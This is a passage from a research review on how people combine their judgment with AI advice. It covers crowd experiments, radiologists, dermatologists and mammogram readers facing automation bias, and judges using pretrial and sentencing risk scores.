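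When participants got no feedback, the person and the AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (−0.17). When participants got feedback, the estimate was slightly positive (0.12), though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when there was no feedback (−0.31) and a gain when there was (0.30), although the interval for the gain ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the right answers.

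None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies that offered it could explain the difference. The reanalysis also uses the same experiments as Vaccaro and colleagues, so it isn't an independent check on their split. But it does give another reason to be careful with that split, because in most of these experiments, participants who were worse than the AI had no reliable way to find this out. In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better AI over time only when they had useful signals to learn from.

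### One task, three levels of skill

Inkpen and colleagues compared people of different skill on the same task. Their 58 participants, aged 18 to 82, already knew the blood-vessel task from playing Stall Catchers. Each judged 140 clips according to the methods section, although the abstract gives 150. They started with 20 practice clips with feedback, then judged 40 alone without feedback, 40 with the AI's advice and feedback, and 40 with advice but no feedback. Half the clips in each round showed stalls, and the advice, when given, was on screen from the start.

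All three simulated AIs were 75% accurate. The volunteers were 66% accurate alone and 73% with advice, so by Vaccaro and colleagues' method this would count as an experiment where the AI was ahead, with augmentation but no complementarity. However, the average hid people well above the AI and people well below it. Inkpen and colleagues sorted the volunteers into three groups by their unaided scores:

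| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 16 | 33 | 9 |
| Accuracy alone | 51% | 68% | 88% |
| Accuracy with advice | 67% | 74% | 88% |
| Accuracy with advice, AI right | 77% | 77% | 91% |
| Accuracy with advice, AI wrong | 36% | 60% | 80% |

(The last two rows follow from the published rates of agreement with the AI.)

Low performers did little better than chance on their own. With advice, 15 of the 16 improved and none got worse, but they still did worse than they would have by copying the AI every time. The middle group improved to about the AI's level, and the high performers did not improve or get worse.

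The last two rows suggest why. The AI was simulated, so its errors probably had little to do with which clips people found hard. If so, unaided volunteers would have been about equally accurate on the clips it got right and the clips it got wrong. On that assumption, right advice raised the low performers' accuracy from 51% to 77%, and wrong advice lowered it to 36%. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the low performers gained far more than they lost. Right advice raised the high performers' accuracy only from 88% to 91%, because they had few errors left to correct, and wrong advice lowered it to 80%. The high performers' gains and losses roughly cancel out when weighted by how often the AI was right and wrong.

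The figures don't quite support Inkpen and colleagues' conclusion that highly proficient users could generally tell when to follow the AI. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 88% of the time would agree with about 88% of its right answers and reject about 88% of its wrong ones. The high performers agreed with 91% and rejected 80%, which is not far from that. The study didn't collect participants' answers before they saw the AI's advice, so it can't show whether they could tell when to follow it.

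Sorting people by a test score can also create false improvements, because some low scorers were just unlucky and will do better next time. In the practice round, the low performers scored 53% and the middle group 68%, almost the same as in the round used to sort them, so luck explains little of their gains. The high performers scored 83% in practice and 88% in the sorting round, so their true unaided level may be somewhat below 88%. If so, the AI could have helped them a little.

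### Why the middle group varied most

Of the 33 middle performers, 20 improved with advice, 2 stayed the same and 11 got worse. Someone about as skilled as the AI can't do much better by always following it or always ignoring it, so the outcome depends more on which advice they accept.

Whether advice helps also depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. On their own, the volunteers recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. One AI recognised 55% of flowing vessels and 95% of stalled ones, another recognised 95% of flowing vessels and 55% of stalled ones, and the third recognised 75% of both.

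| Middle performers working with | Alone | With advice | Finished above the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that caught most stalls | 70% | 80% | 6 of 8 |
| Balanced AI | 66% | 70% | 2 of 12 |
| AI that missed many stalls | 68% | 72% | 5 of 13 |

Only the first of these improvements was statistically significant. The AI that caught most stalls made nearly all of its mistakes on flowing vessels. Across all skill levels, volunteers accepted about 32% of its wrong answers, compared with 52% of those from the AI that missed many stalls.

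A person can therefore be ahead of an AI on one kind of case and behind it on another. The volunteers improved significantly only on the kinds of clip where they had started below their AI. For example, those whose AI was best at flowing vessels went from 75% to 84% on flowing vessels. On stalls, where they had started level with the AI, they went only from 56% to 60%.

The evidence about error types is limited. Only eight middle performers worked with the AI that suited them best, and the three AIs did not differ significantly in how much they helped the 58 volunteers overall. They also did not differ significantly for low performers, who were about equally bad at both kinds of clip.

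Some of the variation in the middle group was probably chance. A score on 40 clips is imprecise, and a rough calculation suggests that if every middle performer had truly improved by six points, about 8 of the 33 would still have scored lower the second time, compared with the 11 who did. Six of the middle performers said they ignored the AI, and four of them got worse. Bad luck or fatigue is a more likely explanation for their decline than Inkpen and colleagues' interpretation, which is that ignoring the AI hurt them. People who ignore advice should do about as well as they did without it.

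### Where the findings disagree

In both Inkpen and colleagues' Stall Catchers study and the meta-analysis, people who were worse than the AI improved with advice but didn't reach the AI's level. People who were better than the AI also gained from advice in the meta-analysis, but the best Stall Catchers players did not.

One possible reason is how far ahead of the AI they were. The crowd workers judging birds were 8 points better than their AI, and the best Stall Catchers players were 13 points better than theirs. A much weaker AI can correct fewer of a person's mistakes and has more chances to mislead them. If human and AI errors were independent, the ratio of cases only the human got right to cases only the AI got right would be about 1.6 for the birds and 2.4 for the best Stall Catchers players. The invented people described earlier, who usually keep their own answers, gain from advice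 up to a ratio of 2, so they would gain slightly on the birds and lose slightly on Stall Catchers. This would mean that advice helps people who are a little better than the AI but stops helping once they are far enough ahead, though nine high performers are too few to confirm it.

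## How do doctors and other trained professionals respond to AI advice?

Doctors also accept wrong AI advice, although the most experienced tend to accept less of it. It is harder to predict whether advice helps them overall. AI suggestions made dermatologists' diagnoses a third more accurate in one experiment, while AI predictions made no difference to radiologists on average in another. Some of this variation comes from the doctors' skill, but some also comes from the quality of the AI and when doctors see its advice.

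### Radiologists and other doctors reading the same X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave the same advice to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. The second group often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short description and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

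The published results imply that the radiologists were right about 90% of the time with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice, compared with about 75% and 38% for the other doctors. The radiologists were more accurate in both situations, but their accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, similar to the gap of about 38 points among the other doctors.

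Every doctor received advice on every case, so the experiment didn't measure their accuracy without advice and can't separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice. Some doctors who missed a diagnosis after wrong advice would have missed it anyway. For example, the difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice was large on X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss them.

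Gaube and colleagues called doctors "susceptible" if they misjudged both cases in which the advice was misleading. By this definition, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors were susceptible. Two cases are too few to tell much about any one doctor. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being wrong on each of these cases, about a quarter would get both wrong. This may be why none of the characteristics the researchers measured, such as years of experience, predicted who was susceptible.

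The radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but its supposed source made no significant difference to their accuracy. They relied on AI advice about as much as on a colleague's, although a researcher who had only asked them about trust might have concluded that they resist it.

The same team used the same X-rays in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), with 106 radiologists and 117 other doctors. This time all the advice was right, and some X-rays had a mark showing the area that had led to the suggested diagnosis. The marks improved the other doctors' accuracy by 5.7% and the radiologists' by 3.4%. Only the other doctors' improvement was statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the two groups responded differently, because the radiologists had little room to improve and the researchers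 recruited fewer people than they had planned. As in the puzzle experiment with ChatGPT, participants couldn't rely too much on the advice, so anything that made it more persuasive would have looked helpful.

### Dermatologists and primary-care doctors

Wrong advice did much less harm in an experiment where doctors gave their own diagnosis first. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors internationally. Their main analysis covered the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors who diagnosed at least ten images and passed an attention check. The doctors looked at a photograph and listed up to three possible diseases in order of likelihood. If the AI's suggestion wasn't on their list, they could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to the list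 or ignore it. They then learned the right answer.

Doctors worked with one of two AIs. One was a real system that was 47% accurate. The other was 84% accurate because the researchers had corrected most of the real system's mistakes to imitate a stronger future system.

On the eight diseases that made up most of the experiment, the dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 27% of the time without help and 36% with the weaker AI. The primary-care doctors' accuracy rose from 13% to 22%. Both groups gained nine percentage points, but the less expert primary-care doctors improved more relative to their starting accuracy (69%, compared with 33% for the dermatologists).

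These accuracies look low partly because the doctors had only one photograph and no patient to examine or question. They also had to think of the disease themselves, while the AI chose from nine categories. The large gap between the dermatologists' accuracy and the AI's here therefore doesn't show that dermatologists would do worse than the AI in a clinic.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell by 1.2 points in both groups, which was not statistically significant. Doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with the AI's wrong one in fewer than 2% of these cases. They were seldom right to begin with, so they had fewer correct diagnoses to abandon than the doctors reading chest X-rays. They had also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and could learn from the feedback after each image how often the AI was wrong. We can't tell from the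 experiment how much each of these factors mattered.

The order of the buttons in the interface affected doctors' accuracy about as much as the AI itself. The button that made the AI's suggestion the leading diagnosis came first for some doctors and last for others. When it came last, the leading diagnosis was correct 12 percentage points less often among dermatologists and 7 points less often among primary-care doctors.

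An average for all patients would hide another difference between the two groups, which depended on skin tone. The weaker AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, but its suggestions widened primary-care doctors' existing accuracy gap between the two by five percentage points. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care doctors know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin.

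### Experience and wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

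*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* usefully adds a reading without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without an AI that marked suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, and the right response was to call the scan unremarkable.

| Share of right answers | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
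|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Brain scans, false alarm from the AI | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy on the mammograms when the suggestion was right, so a study that gave only right advice would have made experience seem not to matter. More experienced readers did much better when the suggestion was wrong, although even the very experienced ones still got most of those mammograms wrong. Nobody graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the drop in accuracy could be because the ones with wrong suggestions were harder.

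The brain scans are better evidence that the advice itself caused the errors. The three groups were about equally accurate on these scans without AI, so the inexperienced readers could recognise a normal scan but gave up their judgment when the AI disagreed. Unaided accuracy alone would not have predicted this. The invented example of novices and experts assumed that everyone keeps their own right answers at the same rate, and this result shows the limits of that assumption. But each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings, and each group probably had just three readers.

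This protection matters more when the AI is wrong more often. If readers responded to suggestions as they did in the mammogram study, an AI that was wrong on 30% of cases (12 of 40) would leave inexperienced readers about 62% accurate and very experienced readers about 71% accurate. If the AI were wrong on only 5% of cases, the figures would be about 77% and 80%. In practice, readers might become less watchful if errors were that rare.

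Wrong AI advice may keep radiologists from looking closely enough to form a correct opinion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, describes a study in which the median radiologist found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists also fixed their gaze on those mammograms less often and for less time. This differs from changing a correct answer after seeing the AI's, and a sequential study, in which participants give their own answer first, would be less likely to detect it.

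When radiologists in training changed their grade of a mammogram in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An AI can therefore make a doctor more confident in a diagnosis without giving them a new reason to believe it.

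### Radiologists with AI, patient history or both

Unlike the chest X-ray and mammogram experiments described so far, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) measured the whole profile, including the doctor's unaided accuracy and the AI's on the same cases. The latest version, from November 2025, covers 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals.

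The radiologists read chest X-rays with no other information, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's predictions, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible abnormality, radiologists gave a probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI, a model published in 2019, also gave probabilities, but its only input was the X-ray.

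Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. These five saw both the X-ray and the patient's history, which may have slightly favoured participants who also saw both. The results were similar under several other definitions of the right answer.

The researchers compared the radiologists with the AI using AUC, the probability that a reader gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own judgments scored 0.88. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and someone who combined the two well would have done better than either alone.

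On average, radiologists did not combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment well. Seeing the predictions shrank the average difference between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, so they weren't ignoring the AI, but their probabilities did not get significantly closer to the right answer. Seeing the patient's clinical history did bring them closer, by 4%. History can help because the same cloudy patch on an X-ray has several possible causes. It is probably pus if the patient has pneumonia and a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

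Although the AI's predictions had no effect on average, they helped when the predicted chance of an abnormality was close to zero and did harm when it was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made radiologists less accurate when they were already confident that an abnormality was absent.

### Why the AI brought little average gain

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how people update their beliefs. It works with odds, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. In simplified form:

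**log odds after advice = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds before advice**

A person who reasons perfectly gives both sources full weight (b = d = 1) and counts the AI's prediction as evidence only to the extent that it adds to what they already know. Radiologists in the study departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight ("automation neglect"), and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

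An invented example shows how these mistakes can make advice harmful. A radiologist sees a shadow on a patient's X-ray and puts the probability of a condition at 80%. Half of similar patients have the condition. The AI estimates 60%. If its evidence were independent of hers, she should multiply her odds of 4 to 1 by the AI's 1.5 to 1, which gives 6 to 1, or 86%. But the AI saw the same shadow. If it usually gives 90% when she gives 80%, then 60% suggests that the X-ray lacks some other sign of the condition, and she should become less confident. If she treats the AI's evidence as independent but gives it only half its proper weight, she still moves up to about 83% when she should have moved down.

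In this model of how people use AI advice, automation neglect can't make decisions worse on its own. Someone who gives the AI too little weight, but makes no other mistake, still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from treating evidence that the person and the AI share as if it were new. Overlapping errors limit what the two can achieve together, and under this model people may also not notice how much of their evidence overlaps with the AI's.

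The experiment also makes some simpler explanations less likely. Only 16% of radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Before starting, they saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and information on its accuracy. These examples may have shown them what the predictions looked like but not when to trust them.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. The AI's own prediction would determine who decides each case, which is a form of confidence-based routing. This conclusion depends on how radiologists used this particular AI. The researchers estimate that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI.

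### Does experience or skill predict who benefits?

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data on 140 radiologists from the same experiment to find out who benefited from AI. They looked at 15 findings on chest X-rays and measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts' average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from increasing error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects were large enough to change some radiologists' rank among their peers.

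Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI. When the researchers combined all three factors in a model, the radiologists predicted to benefit more gained an average of 0.07 points, and those predicted to benefit less gained 0.09.

Unaided skill did not reliably predict how much people benefited from AI advice either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring about 0.36 points of extra benefit. But measuring both on the same cases can exaggerate the benefit for people whose unaided scores were low through bad luck. When the researchers used different cases for each measure, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

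This seems to conflict with the blood-vessel study, where the least skilled volunteers gained most, apparently not just by luck. But those volunteers varied widely in skill, and the AI helped them on average. Among the radiologists the average effect was close to zero, so there was little effect for skill to predict. Most had also read only 30 cases without AI, too few to measure their skill precisely. For three of the 15 findings, weaker radiologists did seem to benefit more, but not after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

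Another possible reason is that two effects cancel out. Weaker readers make more errors for an AI to correct, but they may also be worse at recognising the AI's mistakes, as the inexperienced readers of mammograms and brain scans were.

The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered much more. When a prediction was within 20 points of the right answer, it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by about 17 points, although such predictions were very rare. For AI errors of the same size, radiologists generally did better when the AI's probability was too low than when it was too high.

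Other studies of how experience affects the benefit of AI are just as mixed. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, the right diagnosis was among the top three in 75.4% of readings without AI and 78.3% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and radiologists with little experience were among those who improved most. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which pooled studies of a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement for either junior or senior radiologists.

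Doctors' experience predicts how well they perform with AI better than it predicts how much they gain from it. In Yu and colleagues' data, radiologists who did well alone usually did well with AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, another pooled analysis, found that junior doctors with AI performed worse than senior doctors with AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. Giving junior doctors AI could therefore improve their work without bringing it up to the level of their seniors.

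### Why a job title is a poor proxy

Researchers can't tell from a job title whether a person is better than the AI. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 22% of the radiologists were better than the AI and 78% were worse. The dermatologists were clearly better than the primary-care doctors, but both groups did far worse than the AI on the task they were given. A researcher who assumes that experts are better than the AI would be wrong about all of these people except the 22% of radiologists.

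Years of experience can also be a poor guide to who will benefit from AI advice. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a study of lung cancer, a radiologist with 26 years of experience improved significantly with AI, while one with 15 years did not. The less experienced radiologist had less to gain because he or she was already more accurate without AI. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but judging these two by experience would have wrongly suggested that the less experienced one needed more help.

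A doctor's job title is also a poor guide to the rest of their profile and to whether they will keep a right answer. Seniority happened to identify the readers who stuck to their answers on the brain scans, but it did not predict who benefited overall in the much larger chest X-ray study.

Even an accurate profile goes out of date when the AI changes. With the weaker AI, primary-care doctors were still 5 points less accurate than dermatologists working alone, but with the AI that imitated a stronger future system, they were 4 points more accurate. The radiologists' results come from a 2019 model that could use only the X-ray. A newer system that could also read the patient's history might reduce the radiologists' advantage, so their accuracy gap would have to be measured again.

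### Which crowd findings held among professionals

Doctors, like the crowd workers comparing faces, relied too much on AI advice. In several experiments, they were much less accurate when the advice was wrong. The drop ranged from 1.2 points in dermatology to about 60 points among inexperienced mammogram readers, so no single figure from crowd workers could have predicted it.

Professionals also seem to share the crowd workers' habit of keeping their own right answers more readily than they accept the AI's. Doctors in the dermatology experiment rarely gave up a right leading diagnosis. If the weaker AI was right on about 47% of the images, a rough calculation suggests that primary-care doctors switched to its suggestion in at most 28% of the cases where it was right and their leading diagnosis was wrong. (They could also add the suggestion to their list without putting it first, so they accepted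 more good advice than this figure implies.)

In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, people who were less accurate than an AI improved on average with its advice. The same was true of both groups of doctors diagnosing skin disease. The radiologists reading chest X-rays did not improve on average, though most of them were less accurate than their AI.

Showing the AI's confidence also affected the two groups differently. It did not significantly change the accuracy of the crowd workers predicting incomes. The radiologists could see from the probabilities when their AI was unsure, but its predictions made them perform worse in those cases. Displaying uncertainty was therefore not enough to stop professionals from giving weight to uncertain advice.

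Zhang and colleagues had expected people to use an AI better when they had information it lacked. Clinical history is that kind of information. It made the radiologists more accurate, but the AI's predictions helped those with the history no more than those without it. This is a weak test because the history improved accuracy so little. A doctor who can question and examine the patient has a much larger advantage over an AI than someone reading a few notes beside an X-ray.

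These experiments provide very little evidence about the most encouraging finding from crowd workers, that people who outperform an AI can improve further with its help. Neither group of doctors in the dermatology experiment outperformed the AI, and only about a fifth of the radiologists did. Testing the finding would require professionals who measurably outperform their AI on the same cases, and they will be harder to find as AI systems improve.

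## Do crowd studies of risk scores predict what judges do?

Crowd studies of risk scores correctly predicted that seeing a score does not make people much more accurate. They are a poor guide to how well judges compare with a score, or to why judges depart from it. Unlike crowd workers, who only have to predict what a defendant will do, judges have to decide what should happen to that person.

### What a risk score is for

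After an arrest in the United States, a court decides whether to release the person until trial and whether to require bail, which is money held as security. The judge mainly considers whether the person will come back to court and whether they will be arrested again in the meantime. A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely each is, usually based on age and criminal record. Some courts also use risk scores at sentencing.

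One such score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest on six-level scales, and flags people at high risk of a violent offence. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge sees the ratings and the recommendation, then decides. Most crowd studies cover only the prediction of risk, not the decision about bail or release.

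### What crowd workers did with the task

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared Mechanical Turk workers with COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Each of 400 workers read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Florida, with details such as age, current charge and number of earlier offences. They predicted whether each person would commit another crime within two years, and learned after every answer whether they were right. On average they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

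Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the crowd was 67% accurate when the answers of the 20 or so workers who judged each defendant were pooled. The pooled crowd and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of defendants. These figures imply that both were wrong about roughly 18.5% of defendants, compared with 11.5% if their errors had been independent.

The near tie between workers and COMPAS depended on the conditions of the experiment. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it with similar results, then changed the task. In the original data, 48% of defendants were arrested again. When the question was about arrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11%, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Workers were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. They overestimated the risk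 even though the instructions repeatedly stated how rare it was. (Answering "no" every time would also have scored 89%, so COMPAS's accuracy on this question is less impressive than it looks.)

Workers also ranked defendants less accurately than an existing score when they read fuller descriptions. In one dataset, the half of defendants that workers rated riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison, compared with 74% for the score's riskiest half. Judges usually have a lot of information and seldom find out quickly whether they were right, so these results are probably more relevant to courts than the original tie between workers and a score.

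Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how lay people use risk scores. They built a model about as accurate as those used in courts, and 554 Mechanical Turk workers each estimated the chance that each of 25 defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Workers who saw the model's estimates still predicted less accurately than the model, and more confident workers tended to do worse. The score also pushed workers to raise their estimates 25.9% more strongly when the defendant was Black.

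### Fogliato and colleagues' test of the method

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, ran a similar experiment partly to find out what such studies can show. They used records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania, 42% of whom were arrested again within three years. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis, 531 Mechanical Turk workers each judged 40 short profiles. They got feedback on the first 14 and saw a risk score for the rest. Some saw the score immediately, while others made a prediction first and could then revise it.

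Workers spent an average of 15 seconds on each profile, with a median of 10. Some took a long time to finish the survey, mainly because they took breaks. Careful workers couldn't be identified by their accuracy, because most workers performed about equally well and few were more accurate than the risk score.

The researchers asked workers for both the probability that each person would be re-arrested and a yes-or-no prediction. Workers often predicted re-arrest even when they put the probability well below 50%. Earlier researchers sometimes collected only probabilities and counted anything above 50% as a "yes", which would have misclassified predictions from many of these workers.

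Workers' apparent reliance on the score also differed between the two answers. After seeing the score, workers moved their probabilities substantially towards it but rarely changed a "yes" to a "no" or the reverse. For example, a worker might lower an estimate from 45% to 35% after seeing a score of 30%, and still predict re-arrest. A study that recorded only the final prediction would miss the score's effect on this worker's estimate.

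Some findings about risk scores don't carry over even from one crowd to another. Fogliato and colleagues also did not find the racial difference that Green and Chen had reported. In another of Green and Chen's experiments, workers were more accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing the score, but this did not replicate in Fogliato and colleagues' study.

### Why a judge's accuracy is hard to measure

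Researchers choose defendants whose later behaviour is on record, so they can check crowd workers' predictions. Green and Chen used only defendants whom courts had released before trial. Judges also decide about people who stay in jail, and nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 75 of 100 defendants, and 15 of the 75 are later arrested. If we count those 15 releases as mistakes, the judge was right about the other 60 people released. The judge may have been right about all of the 25 detained defendants or none of them, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 85%.

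Restricting a crowd study to released defendants avoids this problem but changes the mix of cases. Crowd workers never see the people judges considered too risky to release, so even a perfectly measured crowd score can't be compared directly with a judge's performance on a full caseload.

### A randomised trial with a bail judge

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA in each case. The researchers could calculate the PSA's recommendation even when the judge had not seen it. The figures below come from the counts in the paper's 2024 preprint.

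| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

("Release" here means release without a deposit. Some people who get cash bail pay it and go home, and some who don't need to pay stay in jail for other reasons.)

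Seeing the PSA made the judge agree with it somewhat more often, but the share of people given cash bail hardly changed. To test whether the decisions got better despite the missing outcomes, the researchers relied on random assignment, which makes the two groups of cases alike. Both groups should contain about the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble if released without a deposit, even though that proportion is unknown.

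An invented example shows why this is enough. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, H of whom would stay out of trouble if released. Without the score, the judge releases 600 of those H people and unnecessarily imposes cash bail on the other H − 600. With the score, the judge releases 610 of them, so there are 10 fewer unnecessary cash bails, whatever H is. If the score also reduces the number of released people who are arrested from 150 to 140, the judge makes 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases, even though the total number of mistakes is unknown.

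In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to the judge's mistakes overall or to either kind of mistake. The published analysis focuses on new arrests, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise.

They also compared the judge with the PSA alone. The PSA didn't decide any cases by itself, so they could calculate only a range of possible differences. A rough version of the calculation uses the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the score. The judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail. If three-quarters of them had no new arrest, as in the data overall, following the PSA would have meant about 146 unnecessary cash bails. The judge set cash bail for 89 people whom the PSA would have released. Even if all 89 were unnecessary, the PSA would still have produced about 57 more unnecessary bails than the judge.

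The comparison is less clear when releases followed by a new arrest also count as mistakes. On the same assumptions, the PSA would make between 8 and 186 more mistakes than the judge, and the lower figure is close to no difference. Whether this judge outperformed the score depends partly on how much weight each kind of mistake deserves. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly preferable only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest.

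The analysis uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method. It covers one county and compares the same judge's decisions with and without the score, so it provides little evidence about how judges differ. It also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested after release, even if bail would not have prevented the arrest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, distinguishes between arrests that bail would and would not prevent, but this requires stronger assumptions.

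### How often judges are right to override a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in one US city from October 2016 to March 2020 (dates from NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*). Judges saw a risk score and a recommendation but could override it. When they did, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

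Nobody randomised who saw the score in this city. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that studies of this type instead use the fact that courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and that some judges release more people than others. If two judges get similar defendants, the behaviour of people released by the more lenient judge shows how some of the people detained by the stricter judge would probably have behaved. This works only if the judges' cases are comparable, and it gives little direct evidence about people whom every judge would detain.

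The 90% figure is only about overrides, so nine in ten judges wouldn't necessarily be less accurate than the algorithm across all their cases. A judge who follows the algorithm almost every time and overrides it badly once a month would be among the 90%. We also can't tell from the figure whether the algorithm improved the judges' decisions, because all of them had access to it.

The Dane County judge could be one of the minority who improve on a score, or the PSA's recommendations could be too strict for that county. The two studies also measure performance differently. Angelova and colleagues measure misconduct among the people judges release, while the Dane County judge's clearest advantage was in avoiding unnecessary cash bail.

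### Risk scores at sentencing

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia courts adopted risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. However, the researchers could not detect any improvement in public safety or any fall in incarceration. The state had introduced the scores to reduce its prison population, according to Harvard's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), a summary of a talk by Stevenson. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

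Missing outcomes are a problem here too, because someone in prison has little chance to reoffend in the community. Stevenson and Doleac measure changes in overall reoffending and incarceration, so they don't have to judge whether each sentence was right or wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues group Stevenson and Doleac's study with others that compare cases on either side of a score's cut-off, or courts before and after they adopt a score. The differences found in such comparisons can result from some other change rather than the score. The comparisons also can't show which individual departures from the score were mistakes.

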